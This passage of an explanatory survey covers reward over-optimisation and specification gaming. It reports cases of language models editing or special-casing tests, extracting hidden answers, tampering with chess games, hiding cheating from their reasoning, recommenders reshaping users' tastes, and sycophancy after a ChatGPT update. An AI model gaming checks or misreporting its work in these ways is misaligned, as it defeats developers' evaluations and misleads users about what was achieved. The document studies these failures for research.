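That result depends on the normal distribution, in which large errors are extremely rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Investment returns are a standard example.

Suppose true value follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, while the error exceeds a large number $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. True value then exceeds 6 about once in a billion cases, and the error exceeds 6 once in 36. Almost every option with a very high score therefore scores high because of a huge error, and its true value is ordinary.

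Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved the general version. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid V + e \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

so as the pass mark rises, the average true value of the options that pass returns to what a random choice would give. With a sufficiently light-tailed independent error and no upper limit on true value, it grows without bound instead. The "catastrophe" in the title is that all the benefit of optimising disappears, which is milder than the factory's loss. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found something stronger for errors that follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. Among the highest scorers, better scores go with lower true values.

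Heavy tails also weaken a common safeguard. Developers often penalise a system for departing far from its original behaviour, hoping that its measure of success is still reliable for small changes. Kwa and colleagues show that when the measure's error is heavy-tailed, a system can get an arbitrarily high average score while hardly changing its behaviour. It behaves as before almost all the time but very occasionally produces an output whose score is enormously inflated by error.

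### Measurements on language models

These calculations are relevant to language models. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so companies show people pairs of answers and ask which they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and can score any answer. Companies then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Researchers call this process reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model is a learned proxy for what people want, and over-optimisation happens when training raises the scores it gives while the answers get worse.

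Asking people to judge real quality at every stage would be expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model and treated its scores as the true measure of quality. They trained smaller reward models on this "gold" model's preferences, optimised answers against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model.

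They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, called best-of-$n$, has the language model write $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To compare them, they measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are the probabilities of answer $y$ before and after optimisation. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and for best-of-$n$ the usual formula is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ for its square root, the gain in gold score fitted the curves

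$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall, as the factory's value does. With invented constants $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = 2$, which means choosing from about 150 answers. The whole gain is gone at $d = 4$, or about 24 million answers. The proxy score goes on rising throughout.

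These experiments used models from 2022, and Gao and colleagues warned against extrapolating from them. They did not expect their curves to capture the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. That limitation matters more now. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) cites recent reports of software agents that modified the tests meant to check their code.

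Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge of quality, the reinforcement-learning curve fitted their results well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the exact formula is uncertain.

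Kwa and colleagues tested whether heavy tails explain over-optimisation. They looked at the scores that two open reward models gave to thousands of texts, and most of the distributions looked roughly normal. One test, on random strings, was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with extremely high scores and found only small gains. This is puzzling because, by their theorem, light-tailed, independent errors should not cause over-optimisation.

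Kwa and colleagues suggest that this happens because the errors are not independent of quality. For instance, if a reward model overrates confident answers, optimisation may select confident answers to questions the language model cannot answer. Those answers are the most overrated and the worst in quality. Kwa and colleagues do not rule out other explanations, including that the OpenAI reward models used by Gao and colleagues had heavier tails than the open ones.

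Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their mathematical model, the average gain in true reward is at most

$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the spread in the quality of answers, and $p$ the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log(pM)$, further optimisation cannot raise the ceiling, and with a real reward model it risks lowering quality. A developer should therefore let $K$ grow only with the logarithm of the data.

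To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ selection reached with up to 8,192 answers. These peaks followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely. For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so that experiment barely distinguishes the two, but the square root fitted better for the larger proxies. On either fit, the peak rises slowly as data is added. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The gold scores came from another model, and human preferences may not behave as neatly.

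### Defining reward hacking

Researchers use "reward hacking" loosely for all of this. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the term its first formal definition. A proxy is hackable if some change in behaviour can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

Very few proxies are unhackable. If a system can choose its behaviour at random, with any probabilities, an unhackable proxy must rank all possible behaviours exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every behaviour the same score. Even a proxy that ranks the individual options correctly can be hackable, because it may rank random mixtures of them incorrectly.

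An example with three films can show how this happens with the living-room device. A dull documentary gives the family 0 units of enjoyment and gets 0 smiles. A slapstick film gives 1 unit and gets 9 smiles, and an old favourite gives 10 units and gets 10 smiles. The films rank in the same order by smiles as by enjoyment. But if the device has been tossing a coin between the favourite and the documentary, and then switches to slapstick every night, average smiles rise from 5 to 9 while average enjoyment falls from 5 units to 1.

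This happens because expected reward is a weighted average, so the differences in reward between options matter as well as their order. The problem disappears if the device can only pick one film and stick to it. Skalse and colleagues prove that some non-trivial unhackable pairs of rewards always exist when a system has a finite number of behaviours to choose from.

This definition is strict. The smile count is hackable by it even though a device that fully maximises smiles will play the old favourite every night, which is the best outcome for the family. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, proposed a definition closer to what worries developers. It starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, meaning some existing way of behaving, under which the proxy $\tilde r$ and the true reward $r$ are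 positively correlated. Reward hacking occurs if

$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $J_r$ is the expected true reward and $\pi^*_{\tilde r}$ is the behaviour that maximises the proxy. In words, the proxy looked sensible and maximising it made things worse than leaving them alone. With the coin toss as the reference, the smile count passes this test. The factory's output count fails it. If the factory used to vary $x$ between 10 and 40, output and value rose together, and maximising output then ruins it.

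Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising the system for ending up in different situations from the reference policy, whereas the usual penalty compares only the choices it makes in each situation. The difference matters when one unusual act has long consequences. For example, a factory controller that switches off the fire alarm once, and otherwise behaves normally, has made a single odd choice but operates without an alarm from then on. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead corrects the proxy itself. It proves that, under its assumptions, maximising the repaired proxy does no worse than the reference policy, so hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense cannot occur.

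### Do real systems ever reach the limit?

A sceptic can reply that nobody maximises anything to the limit. Engineers stop training, money runs out, and a factory owner will notice serious damage to the building. The alarming part of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem concerns what happens eventually, and optimisation may never get that far in practice.

Marklund and colleagues support this view mathematically by proving what they call Goldilocks' law. For any amount of information about what the designers want, however small, some proxy carrying only that much will improve on the starting point if it is optimised to a limited extent. This holds provided that the best uninformed behaviours are not all equally good in reality. They also point out that most examples of reward hacking in earlier research are benign, and that designers can usually patch a particular failure once they find it.

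But the harm starts before optimisation reaches its limit. The factory is past its best at 50 and, from 80 onwards, worse off than at the start. Gao and colleagues saw real declines with the modest optimisation available in 2022. Stopping in time also requires knowing where the peak is, and the proxy doesn't show it. Gao and colleagues could find the peak because they had a gold model to check against, but a company training a product for real customers has only samples of human opinion.

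A more capable system also finds higher-scoring options under the same objective, so optimising a proxy that was safe with one generation of systems may start to make things worse with the next. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their model, a system that perfectly maximises an objective that judges only outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless the objective contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. Serious damage requires competence. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe.

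Marklund and colleagues' estimate of "enormous" depends on a multiplier of $1/p$, where $p$ here is the greatest chance that a capable system could bring about any particular outcome. The system couldn't achieve most of the outcomes a designer might specify, so the designer has to list many acceptable ones. For software that runs an electricity grid, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

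This estimate is much less secure than the theorem. The basic version assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, but people and trained models often generalise from one outcome to another. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of similar outcomes, but they keep the large multiplier by assuming that every outcome in a group is equally attainable. If a group is as broad as "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt", a capable system can probably reach some outcome in it, and the multiplier shrinks towards one. The theorem is good evidence that perfect optimisation needs a much better objective than weak optimisation does, but it doesn't establish that such an objective is impossible to write.

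Their electricity example is more persuasive than the estimate. The objective is to reduce outages and pass periodic simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the software loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. Outages fall for a while, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. Engineers can restore the thresholds if they compare them with last month's, but if they rely on the outage count and test results, they may not discover the change until the blackout happens.

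## Trained systems that met the objective and missed its purpose

The software that loosens a grid's safety thresholds is a hypothetical example, but researchers have recorded many real systems that scored well on an objective in a way that defeated its purpose. They call this specification gaming, or reward hacking when the score is a training reward.

### A boat, a falling tower and a landing aircraft

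In 2016 OpenAI trained a program by reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Human players understand the aim as finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress round the course, and OpenAI assumed that the points would reflect the race. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei reported in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) that the program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players. Anyone watching could see the problem, but someone who saw only the score would have thought the program was succeeding. Clark and Amodei suggested having such programs imitate human players, or adding a little human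 feedback to the points.

DeepMind (2020) traces the failure to reward shaping, which means paying a system for steps towards a goal that it would seldom reach by luck. Shaping can change which behaviour scores best. It cannot do so if it is "potential-based", so that a move from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ earns

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\Phi$ could measure the distance covered round the course. With $\gamma = 1$, a boat that circles back to its starting point earns nothing for the circle, because it loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out.

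Similar stories are common in digital evolution, where a program keeps the best-scoring candidates, copies them with random changes and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 of them from the researchers involved. In 1994 Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures made of blocks to learn to move over land, and scored them on average speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid, and reached high speeds by falling over. To prevent this, Sims had to let each creature settle before he started measuring its movement.

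In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and scored it in a simulator on how little stress the landing caused. He expected slow progress, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He became suspicious and checked the evolutionary program, then examined the simulator when he found no fault. The evolved software was applying a force too large for the computer to store, so the value rolled over to zero and the simulator scored the landing as perfectly gentle. Feldt's experience led to research on using evolution to find software bugs deliberately.

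GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for other programs, scored each repaired program by the number of tests it passed. When researchers gave it a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. In this and similar cases, the researchers changed the score or forbade certain behaviour until they got real repairs.

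### Language models and their tests

Companies now train language models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics with known answers and code with tests. These "reasoning models" write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their code is often scored in much the same way as GenProg's, by the tests it passes.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found the same kind of behaviour in OpenAI's model o3, as described in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, o3 had to write a program that did a calculation quickly, and a scoring program checked the answer and measured the time taken. METR wanted a faster way of doing the calculation, but o3 wrote code that fetched the answer the scoring program had already worked out and interfered with the timing.

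METR looked for reward hacking by reading runs with implausibly high scores. On tasks with a maximum score, it had another model pick out suspicious runs for people to read. When METR compared the two methods on runs by an older model, each missed cases that the other caught, so its counts are probably too low. It found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 did it in every run. METR suggests that the rate was higher on RE-Bench partly because o3 could read the whole scoring program there, which made the program easier to exploit and may have given o3 the idea.

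People who took the same tests earned money for high scores, but METR knew of only one who had done anything similar. They could also have cheated in simpler ways, such as starting the clock late, but rarely did.

METR removes successful hacks from its published results when it finds them. It advises developers to fix the scoring program rather than penalise a model each time a monitor catches it hacking, because penalties also encourage hacks that the monitor misses.

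### Tasks that no correct program can pass

It can be difficult to tell from a transcript whether a model has cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids most of this difficulty by altering existing coding tasks so that the tests contradict the written specification. For example, if the specification implies that a function should turn 2 into 4, the test in the "one-off" version requires 5, while the "conflicting" version has one test that requires 4 and another that requires 5. The researchers told models to follow the specification and report faulty tests, so a model that passes the tests must have broken its instructions.

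ImpossibleBench altered the tests for 103 competition-style problems and 349 repairs to real open-source software so that a model could pass only by violating the written specification. The "one-off" version changed one test to expect a wrong answer, and the "conflicting" version added a test that contradicted an existing one. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off repairs and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off competition problems. Some models mostly edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others also wrote code that recognised the tests and treated them as special cases.

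In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, five of which involve no programming. In a sales setting, the model can reach its quarterly quota only by recording an invalid sale. In a customer-service setting, the model is supposed to end every conversation with a link for the customer to rate it, and the researchers measured how much more often it left out the link for an angry customer than for a friendly one. Every leading model they tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

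They also compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first further with reinforcement learning. The second model gamed the specification more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Because the models in each pair share a starting point, this is better evidence about the effect of training than a comparison between companies. Some of the increase reflects greater competence, however, because the first models sometimes got stuck before they had a chance to cheat.

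Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported in 2025 that some reasoning models told to win a chess game tampered with the game instead of outplaying their opponent. A Go program might similarly alter the record of the position if it could operate the computer. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* adapted the chess test and some others, and found that o3 hacked by far the most of five models, often after being told not to.

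### What instructions change

Researchers have repeatedly tried making requests clearer, which should stop a model from gaming a test if it does so because nobody told it not to. The results have been mixed. The table combines figures from Zhong and colleagues with some from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, as cited in the online digest *Reward Hacking*.

| Model | Impossible task | Cheating with weaker instructions | With stronger instructions |
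|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | conflicting competition problems | 92% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | conflicting software repairs | 66% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | conflicting software repairs | 55% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | coding problems | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | coding problems | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | operating a computer's screen | 24% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | operating a computer's screen | 13.3% | 3.8% |

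In their strongest wording, Zhong and colleagues told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. This instruction almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems but reduced it much less on repairs to large projects. Opus 4.6 hacked more on the screen tasks when instructed not to.

METR added four different instructions to one RE-Bench task and ran o3 20 times with each. Instructions to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and most runs still included a plan to hack. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists and having real consequences, o3 hacked in 14 of 20 runs. METR concedes that o3 could probably tell that the scenario was contrived.

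Giving a model an acceptable way to give up often prevents cheating better than forbidding it does. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop a software repair and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models several files to process, including an empty one. When they told the models to skip any task they could not do, invented answers for the empty file dropped below 3% for every model except Grok, which still invented one 7% of the time.

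Hiding the tests almost ended cheating in ImpossibleBench, but the models then did worse on the unaltered tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out a different drawback of specific prohibitions. Their instructions named the exact exploit in each setting, but a company would seldom know in advance which one to name.

### Three numbers for GPT-5.6 Sol

By June 2026 this behaviour was common enough to spoil an important measurement, METR's estimate of a model's time horizon. METR gives a model software tasks of many lengths, measured by how long a skilled person needs, and estimates the length at which its success rate falls to 50%. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested on its standard set-up. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal hidden tests. In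 another, the model extracted concealed code that gave the expected answer.

METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the attempts as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

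METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The largest is far beyond the lengths that its tasks can reliably measure. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data from several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The lowest figure could be too high if METR missed some of the cheating, because missed cases count as successes. It could also be too low, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task properly. METR relied instead on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

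OpenAI had the right to review METR's text before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Other measurements from 2026 found the problem in several models. The UK's AI Security Institute gives models hacking exercises with rules about which methods and targets are allowed, and counts any step outside those rules as cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study tried to cheat without being prompted to, and puts GPT-5.4's rate at 14.1%.

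Cursor, which sells coding software, compared scores on a standard benchmark with scores from a stricter set-up meant to cut off access to known fixes. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 91.2% of the tests on the standard benchmark and 82.0% in the stricter set-up. Cursor competes with the companies it tested, so independent confirmation would be useful, but it also reported that its own model had the largest gap on a related benchmark.

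Newer models do not always cheat more. Claude Mythos Preview cheated less than Opus 4.6 in the table above, while GPT-5.6 Sol set METR's record for cheating. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on the model it released in September 2026, cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable.

### Effects on other behaviour

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking in training, such as exploiting tests, could lead a model to more serious misbehaviour elsewhere, including sabotage. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model they call Hacker-Opus to reward hack. Because the version they started from never carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, they consider reward hacking a plausible cause of the misalignment behind such attacks.

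This is stronger evidence than finding both kinds of behaviour in one finished product, because the researchers could compare the model with a version from before the hacking. But they set out to produce a reward hacker, and a company that removes most exploits from its training tasks may see a weaker effect or none. Qi and colleagues doubt that companies can remove every exploit. They say hacking is very hard to eliminate from large-scale reinforcement learning and will probably become harder to eliminate as models improve.

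### How often does it happen?

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories and chose a "greatest hits" selection from 90 submissions, so their collection leaves out experiments that worked as intended, such as those where a creature simply learned to walk. The collection shows that specification gaming can happen in many kinds of system, and they believe it is common, but a collection chosen this way can't show how often it happens.

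The tests on language models do give rates, which range from 0.7% to over 90% because the tasks differ so much. GPT-5's 76% comes from tasks with no legitimate solution, so it does not estimate how often the model cheats at ordinary work. METR's 0.7% for o3 is closer to such an estimate, although it concerns an early version of one model from 2025.

METR's first Frontier Risk Report found cheating in 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report, as METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains. The share of successes that involve cheating would rise with difficulty even if models cheated no more often, because they solve fewer hard tasks honestly. If a model solves half of its tasks honestly and gets through another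 1% by cheating, about 2% of its successes are false. If it can solve only 5% honestly, the same 1% makes up a sixth of its successes. A user who knows only that a solution to a very hard task passed its tests therefore has more reason to suspect cheating than the overall rate of cheating would suggest.

### Bugs and unclear instructions

Some of these cases involved bugs. Feldt's simulator could not store a large number, and GenProg's tests failed to account for an empty list. Designers can repair such bugs, but these cases are still part of the same problem, because training responds to the score the computer actually calculates, including any errors in the calculation. Feldt's faulty simulator would have done no harm if nothing had been searching for high scores.

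A better objection is that the instructions were unclear. In one of METR's tasks, models often wrote code to read answers that they wrongly believed were available. METR counted this as reward hacking but acknowledged that looking for answers that don't exist is not obviously cheating. AISI's exercises require hacking, so a model has to distinguish permitted break-ins from forbidden ones. In the customer-service setting, a tactful person might also hesitate to ask an angry customer for a rating, for reasons unrelated to the score.

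The loosest wording in ImpossibleBench told models both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which was impossible, so a model that passed was still obeying half of its instructions. The next wording dropped the demand to pass the tests, but GPT-5 and o3 still cheated on more than 85% of the conflicting competition problems. Under the strictest wording GPT-5's rate fell to 1%, which suggests that much of its cheating on these problems came from uncertainty about what to put first. That explanation works less well for the software repairs, where GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of the tasks after the researchers had told it to stop if a test was wrong. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues similarly argue that the instructions in most of their own settings were probably clear enough to follow, because at least one model rarely gamed the specification in each.

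### Models that can state the goal

The CoastRunners program had only the screen and the score and no concept of a race, so questioning it could not have revealed that its behaviour missed the purpose of the race. Language models, however, can usually describe what a user wants. After o3 produced its plan to fetch the finished answer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

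One explanation is that the reward did not depend on whether the model knew the intention. If a model sometimes exploited a faulty test during training and received full marks, training would have made similar behaviour more likely, even if the model could have explained what was wrong with it. METR notes that o3 received no reward for its scores in METR's tests, so the habit must have come from training. Another possibility is that models treat some tests as games in which unconventional solutions are welcome. On some tasks, o3 reliably said that its hacks were what the user wanted.

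When AISI asked models that had cheated whether they had done so, they called their actions wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. CyberScoop reports that AISI also found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. A model's statements about a goal are therefore a poor guide to whether it will pursue that goal.

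This complicates Clark's advice to be careful about what people ask of a system. In CoastRunners, the training score was the designers' request. Users of a language model make their requests in words, after a company's training scores have already shaped how the model responds. A user can therefore ask for the right thing and still get behaviour that a faulty test rewarded during training.

A model that understands the intended goal can still help check another model's work. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models read transcripts and look for cheating. The models caught 86% to 89% of it on the competition problems, but only 42% to 65% on the software repairs. In one missed case, Claude Opus 4.1 had written code that contradicted the specification, and the monitor, Claude Opus 4, accepted its excuse that the code was necessary for compatibility with older software.

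## How systems that only give answers still change the world

Most of the language models in the last section could run code or edit files, whereas Dennett's preferred tool only gives advice, and a person decides what to do with it. This may be less safe than it sounds, because people ask for answers in order to use them. A system that outputs only a number or a sentence can still affect what its readers do, and its training may reward some of those effects.

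### Forecasts that move what they forecast

Suppose a traffic app publishes a forecast each morning of how many cars will cross a town's bridge in the rush hour, and some drivers stay away when the forecast is high. If $\theta$ is the forecast and $y$ the average number of cars that then turn up, both in thousands, the effect might be

$$y = 6 - 0.5\,\theta$$

Before the app existed, 6,000 cars crossed on an average day, so the developers first forecast 6,000. Only 3,000 turn up. They retrain on the new data and forecast 3,000, which brings 4,500. The next forecasts are 4,500, 3,750 and 4,125, and they eventually settle at 4,000, the only forecast that comes true after drivers have read it.

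Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Supervised learning normally assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Here the distribution depends on the model, so they write it as $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ and define the performative risk as

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

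where $Z$ is a single case, such as the bridge on one morning, and $\ell$ is the loss. The parameters $\theta$ appear twice because changing them changes both the forecast and the traffic. Retraining allows only for the first change, since it looks for the best forecast of the traffic that the previous model produced.

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. For the bridge, a forecast of 4,000 is both stable and optimal, provided that the day-to-day variation in traffic is the same whatever the forecast.

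The two come apart in Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin whose bias grows with the forecast. With one choice of numbers, a forecast of 50% heads produces heads 70% of the time, and every ten points added to the forecast add two points to the real chance. If $\mu = 0.2$ is the coin's own bias and $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the strength of the forecast's influence, the stable and best forecasts exceed 50% by

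$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon} = 0.25, \qquad \theta_{\text{best}} = \frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon} \approx 0.33$$

The stable forecast is 75%, and the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. The best forecast is about 83%, although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The best forecast has a slightly lower average squared error than the stable one (0.183 against 0.188) because the exaggeration makes the coin more lopsided, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict.

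Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function has a suitable shape and the data respond mildly enough to changes in the model. In the bridge example, each miss is half the size of the one before, but the misses would grow if every extra thousand cars in the forecast kept away more than a thousand. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of later research, describes a version of retraining that changes the model more slowly to prevent large jumps. Under similar conditions, the stable model is close to the best one, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (*Outside the Echo Chamber*, 2021) point out that the two can be far apart in general, and develop methods for finding the best model directly.

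The model with the lowest performative risk is the one whose predictions have the lowest error once people have acted on them. A bank that judges an applicant risky may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank's model can then look accurate because the high rate helped cause the defaults it predicted. Performative risk does not measure whether the borrower could have repaid a loan at a lower rate. One proposed remedy, the counterfactual oracle, is scored only when nobody reads its answer, so that the answer cannot influence the outcome used to score it.

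### When changing the users improves the score

A recommender system chooses which articles, videos or products to show each user. If its developers score it on how well it predicts clicks, it can raise its score by learning what users like or by making them easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. Such changes can be welcome, as when a collision alarm prevents the crash it predicted. But the owners of a news site who asked for accurate predictions probably didn't want the system to achieve them by narrowing readers' interests.

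Training does not always lead a system to this second route. A recommender that learns only from whether its latest prediction was right is not rewarded for making a reader more predictable next week. Krueger and colleagues tested how easily that protection fails. In one test, a program predicted two random quantities that both averaged zero, so the right prediction for each was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable in the next round, which reduced later errors. With ordinary training, the program kept making the right predictions. The researchers then left the loss function unchanged but added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations often learned the wrong prediction, because copies that made it had lower errors later on.

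They also simulated a news site whose readers became more interested in whatever topic they saw and visited less often if they disliked the top article. With population-based training, the recommender reached high accuracy faster, but readers' interests drifted further and the mix of readers changed sooner. They tried moving the copies between environments so that no copy benefited from its own influence, which worked in the simple tests but not on the news site. Companies may create the same incentive without population-based training. If a company tries several recommenders for a month and keeps the most successful, it may select one that has changed its users, even if each recommender learned only from immediate clicks.

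Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose tastes drifted towards what they expected the system to offer. They trained one recommender for immediate engagement and another, by reinforcement learning, for engagement over the whole series of interactions. They then judged the same recommendations by the users' original tastes and by the tastes those users would have developed under random recommendations.

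| Recommender | Value by current tastes (engagement) | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the other two values added to its objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by changing its users' tastes so that they enjoyed things they would once have found worthless. Training only for immediate engagement reduced the shift but did not prevent it. Adding the other two values to the objective worked much better but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though a company that sells advertising might consider it large.

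Both groups built the effect into their simulations. Krueger and colleagues wrote rules that made readers' interests change, and Carroll and colleagues made users with certain tastes more predictable, so that a recommender would gain by shifting users toward those tastes. Their results are good evidence that training can exploit such an opportunity, but they are not evidence of how often commercial recommenders do so. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence on preferences occurs in practice.

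### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a language model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The release finished on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback.

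OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it called an early assessment, the company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and the company did not report retraining the model without the ratings to see whether the sycophancy disappeared.

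The update did well in automated tests before release, but none of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. A small group of users tried the update and liked it, and OpenAI released it because of their response. The company's measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to earn thumbs-ups was likely to do well.

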